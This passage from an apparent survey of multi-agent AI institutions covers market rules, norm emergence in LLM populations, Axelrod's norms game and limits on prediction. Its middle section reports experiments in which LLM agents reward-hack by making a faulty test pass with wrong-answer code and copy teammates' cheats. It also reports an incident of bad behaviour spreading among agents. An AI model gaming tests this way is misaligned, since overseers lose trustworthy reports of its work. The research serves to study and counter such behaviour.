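| Rules | Share of possible gain | Average number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: a program matches sealed bids and asking prices | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous auction: traders arrive in turn and accept or make offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
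| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4% | 1.91 |

Some of the loss in pairwise bargaining comes from the pairing itself. A buyer who values the item at 50 can't trade with a seller whose cost is 85, however well they bargain. Even if every pair that could gain from trading did so, the total gain, averaged over all possible pairings, would be 101.25, about 84% of the maximum. The remaining loss, from 84% to 56%, comes from pairs that could have traded but failed to agree.

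The rules also affected who benefited. When sellers posted prices, buyers received 84% of the gain. When buyers posted prices, they received only 14%. In both cases, the side posting prices made them so attractive that the other side got most of the gain. The two sets of rules were almost equally efficient, so a designer who looked only at efficiency could overlook this difference.

The best set of rules differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain in the call market but only 35% in the continuous auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64% in the call market and 81% in the auction. Designers therefore need to test rules with the agents that will use them, and test again when those agents change. The experiment covered only one small market, so it is weak evidence about which rules would work best elsewhere.

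### Better rules or more capable agents?

A designer whose group of agents performs poorly can improve the rules or replace the agents with more capable ones. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, August 2026) compares these options. In one task, a group had to use the clues on 16 cards, one per card, to find the right answer among 12. Under the best rules, four agents each received four different cards. A program checked their reports against the cards and entered the reports in a shared table, which another agent used to work out the answer.

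With these rules, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 58 percentage points more often than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B was without them, using the same number of model calls. The gain came from making all the clues available. When only three agents took part, with two cards each, the small model was right just 26% of the time. In another task, where several reports repeated the same misleading clue, checking the reports against the original records gave the small model a 68-point advantage over the large one.

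However, more capable models can make such rules unnecessary. Han gave three newer models the raw information for three tasks and tested whether rules for organising it helped. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, so a designer may be able to drop such rules after upgrading the agents. Rules that restrain self-interest are different, because a more capable firm in the Cournot market would have just as much to gain from collusion.

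Han also simulated agents that might send false reports for their own benefit. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was 13.5 points higher than when the agents had more accurate information but no audits. When an audit couldn't tell whether a report was false, sanctions made no difference, whatever their size. This follows from the deterrence condition, because S has no effect if p is zero. It remains unclear how language models would respond to such sanctions, because the two models that Han let write the reports were honest in all 2,400 decisions.

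### Institutions for AI agents

*Institutional AI* tested one institution in one market. In November 2026, Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposed seven general principles, drawn mostly from research on human institutions. Törnberg illustrates them with scientific journals in which AI agents write, review and edit the papers:

1. **Reciprocal contribution:** those who benefit from a shared resource help to provide it. An operator has to review papers before submitting any.
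2. **Accountable authority:** editors keep their position by making good decisions, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
3. **Separate functions:** deciding whether a paper is sound is separate from deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. **Independent judgement:** reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, use different families of models. They record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.
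5. **Criticism and correction:** the journal rewards replications and can revise the status of a published claim.
6. **Human direction:** people set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
7. **Adaptation:** people monitor how the rules work in practice and revise them.

Several of these principles become harder to apply when the participants are programs. A human reviewer who cheats can lose a reputation that took years to build, but the operator of a banned agent can start a copy under another name, so the ban barely penalises the operator and S is close to zero. Törnberg would therefore hold the person or organisation behind an agent responsible, and keep records of which model produced each contribution. This works only if the institution can identify operators reliably.

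Agents may also follow a rule without serving its purpose. If reviewing earns the right to publish, an agent can produce hundreds of worthless reviews or exchange favourable ones with other agents. Törnberg suggests that agents also review the reviews, but those second reviews could have the same problem.

Another risk is capture, in which the people or agents who run an institution use it for their own benefit. If editors earn more authority by making good decisions, established editors can gradually accumulate most of the power. Those who judge past decisions may also favour agents that agree with them. Appeals help only if the agents that hear them are independent of the editors, which is difficult to ensure when many agents run on the same model. Agents can also develop informal practices that get round the formal rules.

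Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that puts five of the principles into practice.

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a much larger institution, already running, in which about 10,000 research agents share limited computing power. They summarise their approach as "build institutions, not instructions". A human announces a topic and a budget, agents that lead research groups submit proposals, and three AI judges score them independently. The human can influence the choice of projects but doesn't assign any work.

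Research groups in this society proposed and tested a way to train language models by starting from a smaller trained model. One group reported that it reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power, but not every other group got the same result. Agents can write proposals with almost no effort, so one small call for proposals drew close to 100, a problem that human funders face less severely. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee, a limit for each lab or a quick first screening. They have not yet compared the society with the same agents working independently or under a central planner, so it is too early to tell how much its institutions contribute.

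## Can agents create and enforce norms by themselves?

An institution needs someone to run it, and monitoring is often the hardest part. Castelfranchi hoped that agents could do much of this work themselves. He preferred social control, in which agents make one another conform to norms. He divided it into four kinds, according to whether it comes from a central authority or from ordinary agents, and whether anyone intends it. The littered street can illustrate all four.

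| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Central | The council fines people who drop litter. | The council puts up street lights to prevent accidents, and people litter less because others can now see them. |
| Decentralised | Residents agree to speak to anyone who drops a cup. | A man scowls at someone who drops a cup, and onlookers decide to hold on to theirs. |

A man who scowls at someone for dropping a cup may want that cup picked up, but he isn't thinking about the onlookers. His scowl could still do more to keep the street clean by influencing them than by influencing the litterer.

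Castelfranchi expected decentralised control, including the unintended kind, to suit open systems. Much of the case for it rests on the same features that make those systems hard to manage. Some agent is usually close enough to notice a violation, even though nobody sees the whole system. Agents on the spot can object to harmful actions that the designers didn't foresee and no rule mentions. They can also refuse to deal with a stranger whose program nobody can inspect.

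To create and enforce norms by themselves, agents have to agree on how to behave, and some of them have to make the others comply. Agreement is easier than enforcement when the agents don't care which behavior they settle on.

### Agreeing on a convention

When a phone call drops, either caller can ring back, as long as they don't both try at once. A convention settles who calls. In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues distinguish conventions from norms, which oblige people to act in a certain way and expose violators to punishment. The phone convention doesn't need punishment because callers who ignore it get a busy signal.

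The standard model of how a population arrives at a convention is the naming game. Agents have to agree on a word for some object, and they meet in random pairs:

1. One agent, the speaker, says a word it knows for the object. If it knows several, it picks one at random, and if it knows none, it invents one.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list.
3. If the hearer does know the word, both agents forget every other word on their lists.

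Four agents could reach agreement in six meetings:

| Meeting | What happens | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "bip" and says it to B | bip | bip | – | – |
| 2 | C invents "dax" and says it to D | bip | bip | dax | dax |
| 3 | A says "bip" to D | bip | bip | dax | dax, bip |
| 4 | D says "bip" to B | bip | bip | dax | bip |
| 5 | B says "bip" to C | bip | bip | dax, bip | bip |
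| 6 | A says "bip" to C | bip | bip | bip | bip |

If D had happened to say "dax" in the fourth meeting, the group might have ended up with "dax" instead. A word that gets slightly ahead tends to pull further ahead, because more agents hear it and every successful meeting removes the other words from both agents' lists. Once it is the only word any agent knows, these rules can't change it. The model predicts that the population will agree on a word, but not which one.

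### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tried a version of this game with language-model agents. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions and the points it had earned in them. The prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a population, so no agent had an instruction or reward for getting the whole group to agree.

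All four models tested, which are now more than two years old, settled on a shared letter. Three took about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also agreed at a similar speed, although group size can matter in other ways.

The choice of letter was less arbitrary than the naming game predicts. In a simpler version with only the letters M and Q, all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, even though agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

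The preference appeared only after agents had some experience. Agents almost always repeated their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. After two failures in a row, however, they chose M 55% of the time if they had played Q and then M, and 85% of the time if they had played M and then Q. If they had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have added up to 100%. The imbalance gave M a small lead, which later interactions enlarged. A designer who tested agents only before their first interaction would have missed the preference.

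### Overturning a convention

The researchers also tested how firmly a population holds to its convention. They started with every agent remembering only the agreed letter, then added a committed minority that always played the other one. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest when the population started with the letter it tended to favour, and when it started with the other.

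| Model | Population | Starting with the favoured letter | Starting with the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues say experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, but no single figure would be a safe guide to these models. The numbers are also rough, because each condition had only ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

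A designer could use committed agents to lead a population toward a better convention. In an open system, anyone else could use them to lead it toward a convention they prefer, and one agent in 48 could be enough.

### Do the models just remember the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to calling this spontaneous. The first was that the simulation code includes the naming game's rule for discarding words after a match, which makes later matches more likely whatever the models do. The second, more general one was that the models had probably read about such games in training and might be reproducing a known result instead of working out a convention from experience.

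To test this, the two researchers showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked each ten times what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models recognised it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a success was to repeat the same choice. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that these models were describing a game between two players. When asked directly, every model they tested said that it faced a single opponent. The advice to keep repeating a successful choice is sound in that game but would prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs would match on different letters in the first few rounds and then stick to them. The rule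 for discarding words doesn't explain how these pairs would come to agree with each other either, and because it treats all letters alike, it can't explain why M won 40 times out of 40.

The results with committed minorities are even harder to explain as recall. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established convention without any outside pressure, whereas a model that was simply following the textbook would have kept to it, especially while all the other agents still used it.

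The reply makes a good case that the collective result was not in the training data. It doesn't rule out that training shaped the individual moves, and it probably shaped them a lot. That matters to anyone who wants to use these populations as evidence about people. It matters less to an engineer, who can use agents that coordinate even if they learned to by reading about coordination. But such agents may do worse in a situation nobody has written about, and the experiment can't test this because the naming game is so well known. Barrie and Törnberg note a similar effect in humans, since economics students are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

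### Axelrod's norms game

Agents in the naming game want to match each other, so nobody has to enforce anything. Keeping a street clean is harder because each person gains by littering. In 1986 Robert Axelrod studied whether agents could sustain such a norm by punishing one another. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe the rules of his simulation in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

Each of 20 agents in turn gets a chance to break the norm. An agent that breaks it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. Before deciding, the agent learns the probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent would see the violation. Any agent that sees it may punish the violator, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2.

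Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, with values from 0 to 1. It breaks the norm if its boldness is greater than S, and it punishes a violation it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness, V. After every four rounds, the most successful agents produce two copies each and the least successful produce none, with occasional random mutations. This can represent agents imitating whoever does best, or operators replacing weak programs with copies of strong ones.

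A violator has 19 potential punishers, each of whom punishes it with probability S · V. Breaking the norm therefore raises an agent's own expected score only if

3 > 19 · 9 · S · V = 171 · S · V.

At the start, average vengefulness is about 0.5, so a violation benefits an agent only if S is below about 3.5%, and bold agents soon die out.

Vengefulness then declines too, because an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes another, while everyone benefits from the deterrence. Agents that leave the punishing to others therefore do better, and eventually a bold mutant can break the norm unpunished. Of Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations, two ended with bold agents and hardly any punishment, two with little boldness and little vengefulness, and one with an enforced norm. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, ran the game ten times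 for a million generations, and the norm collapsed every time.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Agents could also punish anyone who saw a violation and ignored it, again losing 2 points themselves and taking 9 from the agent they punished. Ignoring a violation saves an agent 2 points, but any of 18 others may see it do so and punish it. Its expected loss is 18 · 9 · S · V, where S is the chance of being seen and V is the others' vengefulness. When V is 0.5, this loss is 81 · S, so an agent loses less by punishing the violation whenever S is above about 2.5%. In runs of 100 generations, the metanorm produced vengeful agents that rarely broke the norm.

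The remedy depends heavily on Axelrod's assumption that the same trait controls whether an agent punishes violators and whether it punishes those who ignore violations. Punishing those who ignore violations also lowers the punisher's payoff, and nobody punishes agents that fail to do it. An agent that punished only violators would avoid this loss, but the shared trait prevents Axelrod's agents from doing so.

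### The same game over a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo reprogrammed Axelrod's simulation nearly 20 years later, when computers could run it for far longer. Axelrod had concluded that metanorms can prevent violations if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo showed that starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can eventually turn any population into any other. Using Axelrod's numbers, they found that metanorms usually fail to prevent violations. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the norm had collapsed by the end of nearly 70% of their 1,000 runs, each lasting a million generations.

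The norm's success contributes to its collapse. When nobody breaks it, nobody has to punish, so an agent with no vengefulness scores as well as any other. Average vengefulness can then drift down by chance without any visible effect. If a bold mutant appears while vengefulness is low, the mutant's descendants take over.

Restoring the norm is much harder. Suppose everyone breaks it at every opportunity and one fully vengeful agent appears. On average, that agent sees about half of the 19 violations in a round and loses 19 points by punishing them, while each of the other agents loses only 4.5 points from its punishments. The enforcer is therefore well behind the others even before it has punished anyone for failing to punish violations.

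Mahmoud and colleagues then found that the 70% depended on a small detail of the copying rule. An agent produces two copies if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average. When nobody breaks the norm, all scores are zero, so the average and the standard deviation are zero too, and every agent qualifies. The program then makes 40 copies and discards 20 at random, which can change the population a lot even though all the agents scored the same. In one case, the average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation. When they made one copy of each agent in this situation instead, the norm collapsed in only 12.8% of 1,000 runs.

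The mutation rate also mattered. In sets of ten runs, the norm collapsed in 80% of runs when the rate was around 0.5% and in none when it was 0.01%.

A million generations is too long to matter for most human customs, but trading programs can interact millions of times in a short period. A designer who relies on agents to punish each other should ask how long the norm has to last, and check periodically that agents would still react to a violation. Police forces have an advantage because their members are paid even when there is no crime.

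### Punishment can support almost anything

An agent gains by breaking the norm when 3 > 171 · S · V, a condition that doesn't include the harm to other agents. If the forbidden act gave each of the others a point instead of taking one away, vengeful agents would deter it just as effectively, and the group would miss out on 22 points each time they did.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proved a general version of this in 1992. Agents can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it helps the group, if they punish both those who depart from it and those who fail to punish. Haynes and colleagues take the example of duelling from Axelrod. Army officers considered it a duty to defend their honour, and many broke the law to do so. Their fellow officers enforced the norm quite well without any central authority, which is how Castelfranchi hoped agents would behave.

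Nobody can repeal a norm that emerges informally among agents. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed three defects of a society that has only informal norms: people may disagree about what the norms require, the norms are slow to change, and enforcement is haphazard. Haynes and colleagues therefore suggest that designers look for norms as they emerge, evaluate them, and then encourage or discourage them. Designers would then still decide which norms are good, even if agents enforce them.

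### Cheating that spreads

The simulated agents in Axelrod's game know exactly what counts as a violation, but language-model agents have to work out what their group expects, and they may learn it from the wrong examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

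The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly submit a correct solution that failed the test, or report the problem. They could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer required by the test. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

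When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example of cheating to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the statement.

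Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a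 second problem under the same arrangement.

Vaid considers both whether this is a norm and whether agents were just copying code that worked. The sentence about acceptance affected agents even though it showed them no method, which suggests that they were looking for permission. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that they wanted a method too, since a rejection is the opposite of permission. Both probably played a part.

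No teammate punished anyone for being honest, so this falls short of the enforced bad norms that Boyd and Richerson described. The automatic checker came closer, because it rejected honest solutions for failing the faulty test and accepted cheating ones. In Castelfranchi's table, this is unintended central control, and it pushed agents away from the written rule.

The models differed a great deal. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold in every setting, because Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

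### Can honest agents stop it?

Vaid also tested decentralised control by having an honest agent post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. The number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when the 64 honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

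These are large effects for a few lines of text, and they support Castelfranchi's view that ordinary agents can influence each other without a central authority. The effects also depended on what the central authority had already done. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. The warning's placement mattered too, as a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code made almost no difference.

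The experiments don't show that agents would give such warnings on their own, because Vaid arranged for the warnings to be given. Evidence from real systems is mixed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour spread through a message board, and so far there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which would make them an unrepresentative sample. In a case that Vaid cites, agents reported a cheat to the others but had no means of stopping it.

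Axelrod's game suggests why willing enforcers might disappear, but it may overstate how much language models lose by enforcing norms. An agent loses very little by posting a warning in a chat, whereas Axelrod's punishers lose two-thirds as much as a violator gains. Operators also shape how language models behave by training or choosing them, so a model needn't stop giving warnings just because silence has a slight advantage. It might stop if operators kept only the agents that finished the most tasks, since an agent that reports a faulty test doesn't pass it.

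Castelfranchi's claim therefore holds up in a weaker form. Agents can settle on conventions with no one in charge, and small efforts by other agents can change their behaviour. Neither process favours the outcome the designer wants. One committed agent overturned a convention in some populations, and 64 silent honest agents did not stop one cheater's method from spreading.

Castelfranchi always meant social control to work alongside other approaches, and Vaid's advice fits that. Vaid recommends that the system mark work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see and honest agents have had a chance to object. Vaid also suggests giving those agents a way to get an acceptance reversed. The warnings would still come from the agents, but the designer would have to make sure the official record didn't contradict them.

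## What limits prediction in principle?

Jennings called the outcomes of agents' interactions inherently unpredictable, which could mean several things. There may be no general method for answering a question about the system, or the only method may take as long as letting the system run. The result may depend on early accidents too small to measure. Or the agents may change their behaviour in response to the forecast. Each obstacle rules out a different kind of prediction, and a designer can get round some of them.

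### Questions that no procedure can answer

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of an endless grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) illustrates one of the patterns that move, the glider, which travels one cell diagonally every four steps.

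A stream of gliders can carry a string of digits, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0. If a second, unbroken stream crosses the first with the right timing, gliders from the two streams collide and vanish in pairs. Where the first stream has a gap, a glider from the second gets through. The second stream therefore comes out carrying the first stream's digits with the 1s and 0s swapped.

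*On the Dynamic Qualitative Behaviour of Universal Computation* (Zenil, 2012) describes how parts like this combine into logic gates and circuits. With enough of them, Life can run any program. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) presents a circuit in Life that simulates Life, with a machine-checked proof that it works.

But no program can predict what all programs will do. Suppose that a program P could determine whether any given program will ever stop. Someone could then write a program that runs P on its own code and does the opposite of what P predicts. P would be wrong about that program, so P cannot exist, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. *Playing Games with Algorithms* mentions that, as a consequence, no procedure can determine for every starting pattern in Life whether it will die out. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

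Even a single row of cells can imitate any computer. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can imitate a very simple computer called a cyclic tag system. *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) describes this system, which has a string of digits and a list of words that it goes through in a fixed cycle. At each step the system deletes the first digit of the string, and if that digit was a 1, it adds the current word to the end. With the words 11 and 0, the string 1 becomes 11, then 10, then 011, then 11.

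*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) explains that such a system can carry out any computation, given a suitable list of words. In Rule 110, groups of moving patterns represent the digits and words, and their collisions delete digits and add words.

This rules out a single method that works for every starting pattern, but many individual patterns are easy to predict. For example, a two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two.

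Mathematicians can also settle much harder individual questions about Life. Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, proved that two patterns, one a 90-degree rotation of the other, can each still appear after any number of steps, but never on the same grid. The proof works backwards in time. A grid that contains the first pattern must also have contained it two steps earlier, and the further back one goes, the longer the vertical strip of fixed cells that must have run through it. The second pattern requires a horizontal strip in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips would cross and require different values in the same cell.

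Undecidability also requires unlimited space. A finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, so Life must eventually repeat one and then cycle. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) notes that simulation can therefore always settle the question on a finite grid, though it may take an enormous number of steps.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that undecidability applies to every truly autonomous agent. But the proof assumes that the agent can use its surroundings as unlimited memory. A trading program on a server with fixed memory can't do this, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

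Designers also have the advantage of choosing the system, so they don't need a method for predicting every possible society of robots. The TERMES team could prove that its robots always finish the building because it chose rules that made a proof possible.

### When waiting is the fastest method

A finite system's behavior can still take too long to compute. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible arrangements. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Most patterns on such a small grid settle down long before that, but nobody knows a method that is fast for all patterns on large finite grids.

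Stephen Wolfram, who studied simple cellular automata systematically, calls a process computationally irreducible if no one can find its result with much less work than running it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, for lack of a sharper definition. The difference matters for real systems, though, because we can answer every question about a finite system's future by running it long enough, and the only problem is how much computation that takes.

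Some rules do have shortcuts that let us predict a feature of the outcome without running every step. Under Rule 22, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of itself and its two neighbours is 1. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if the row starts with a single 1, then after an even number of steps m it contains 2ᵏ ones, where k is the number of 1s in the binary form of m/2. For a million steps, m/2 is 500,000, which has seven 1s in binary, so the row contains 2⁷ = 128 ones.

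Rule 30 looks just as simple. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell copies its left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1, the middle cell's values begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reported that the sequence had not begun to repeat in the first billion steps, and offered a prize for proving whether it ever does. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the middle cell never settles on one value. It is still unknown whether it eventually enters a longer cycle.

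Whether Rule 30 has a shortcut is also an open question. A very simple one would be a machine that reads the step number in binary, starting from the last digit, and outputs the value of the middle cell at that step. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that such a machine would need at least 8,191 internal states. This makes an easy shortcut unlikely but doesn't exclude a more sophisticated one.

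The case is stronger for Rule 110 because, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), it can imitate a universal computer with only a polynomial delay, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the original number. A method that could always cut a billion steps of Rule 110 to a few dozen would therefore shorten every other computation by a similar amount, but theorists have proved that some long computations can't be shortened that much.

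Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but designers can still run a copy of the system before they start the real one. This takes little compute for simulated robots, but a rehearsal with 10,000 language-model agents may take as much as the real run. The copy also has to start in a state close enough to the original's, and in some systems only an exact match is enough.

### Early accidents that last

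In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles at every step, a measurement that is off by one part in a million becomes useless after about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more steps.

Such a system can still be predictable in the long run. Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* gives the example of the weather. Forecasters can predict tomorrow well and the seasons roughly, but do badly in between. A gust of wind today may determine whether it rains on a particular day next month, but it doesn't affect how warm July usually is.

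In a path-dependent system, early accidents affect even the long-run average. The classic example is an urn studied by the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each new ball could represent a person who moves to a town and takes up the habit of one randomly chosen resident.

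The first draw is red half the time. After a red draw, the urn has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. All possible mixes remain equally likely at every later stage, so when the urn holds 100 balls, each number of red balls from 1 to 99 has a 1 in 99 chance.

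In any one urn, the share of red balls eventually settles down. What an observer can predict about the final share depends on when the observer looks:

| Balls in the urn | Expected final share of red | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 50% | 29 points |
| 8 red, 2 blue | 80% | 12 points |
| 80 red, 20 blue | 80% | 4 points |
| 800 red, 200 blue | 80% | 1.3 points |

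At the start, 50% red is the correct average over many urns but a poor forecast for any one of them, because only one urn in ten will end up between 45% and 55% red. If a designer ran 1,000 simulations and reported the average, the figure would be accurate, but hardly any real system would match it.

An early intervention can also be far smaller and have the same effect. Adding one red ball at the beginning raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, the same increase takes 500 extra red balls.

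Pólya's urn can settle at any share, but if people follow the crowd more strongly, only a few outcomes are stable. Suppose each newcomer asks three randomly chosen residents, with repeats allowed, and adopts the habit of the majority. If 60% of residents have the red habit, the probability that the next newcomer adopts it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. The larger group's share therefore tends to grow, and in the end almost everyone has the same habit. An observer can name the two possible end states on the first day without knowing which one will occur.

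The language models in the naming game could also settle on either of two conventions, M or Q, but their hidden bias toward M made the result much easier to predict. Path dependence limits prediction less when agents favor one option from the start and someone has measured that bias.

### Forecasts that change what people do

The commuters who all read the same congestion report made it wrong by acting on it. Arthur (1994) built a famous problem around this effect in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. Each person knows only how many came in earlier weeks, and goes if they expect fewer than 60.

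If everyone trusts the same forecast, everyone makes the same decision, so attendance is either 0 or 100. A forecast of 0 brings all 100 people, and a forecast of 100 brings nobody. Any other forecast is wrong because attendance can only be 0 or 100. So no forecast that everyone trusts can be correct, even if the forecaster has unlimited computing power and perfect information about the past.

In Arthur's simulation, people used different methods to predict attendance. Suppose attendance in the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects next week to be like last week predicts 35 and goes. Someone who expects attendance to be as far above 50 as it was below 50 last week predicts 65 and stays at home. Someone who expects attendance to repeat every five weeks predicts 76 and also stays at home. Arthur gave each person several methods from a pool of several dozen, and each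 person used whichever was currently most accurate.

Attendance never settled down, but it averaged 60. People kept changing which methods they used, yet on average 40% of the methods in use predicted more than 60 and 60% predicted fewer. Arthur explained this split by supposing that 70% of the methods in use predicted more than 60 for a while. Only about 30 people would then come, which would favour methods that predicted about 30, and attendance would recover.

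He thought this would be hard to prove, and later work makes the result less exact. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol* cites an analysis in which average attendance stays between half the population and the threshold, here between 50 and 60. *El Farol Revisited* proposes that average attendance settles at the threshold people perceive, which may differ from the real one. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, however, even agents with no intelligence organise themselves around the comfort level.

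Average attendance of 60 doesn't tell us much about how good the evenings are. If 20 people come one week and 100 the next, the average is 60, but most visits are to a packed bar. Even without such swings, 60 is a poor target. If each person goes independently with a probability of 60%, the bar has 60 or more people on slightly over half of evenings. If the probability is 50%, that happens on only about 3% of evenings.

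Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested a small version of the problem on language models that are all now more than a year old. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. With three agents and room for one, agents that each used the resource at random with a probability of one in three would have overloaded it only 25.9% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloading to models reasoning alike and therefore tending to act at the same moment.

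That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they were told to earn as many points as possible, and an agent that stayed away also earned a point when the others caused an overload. Suppose three agents share a resource with room for one, and each goes half the time. An agent then has a one in four chance of earning a point whether it goes, which requires both others to stay away, or stays away, which requires both others to go. No agent gains by changing its behavior, and the resource is overloaded half the time. The smaller models did about as badly as self-interest would predict, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. The groups were tiny, and the comparison between larger and smaller models did not control for every other difference.

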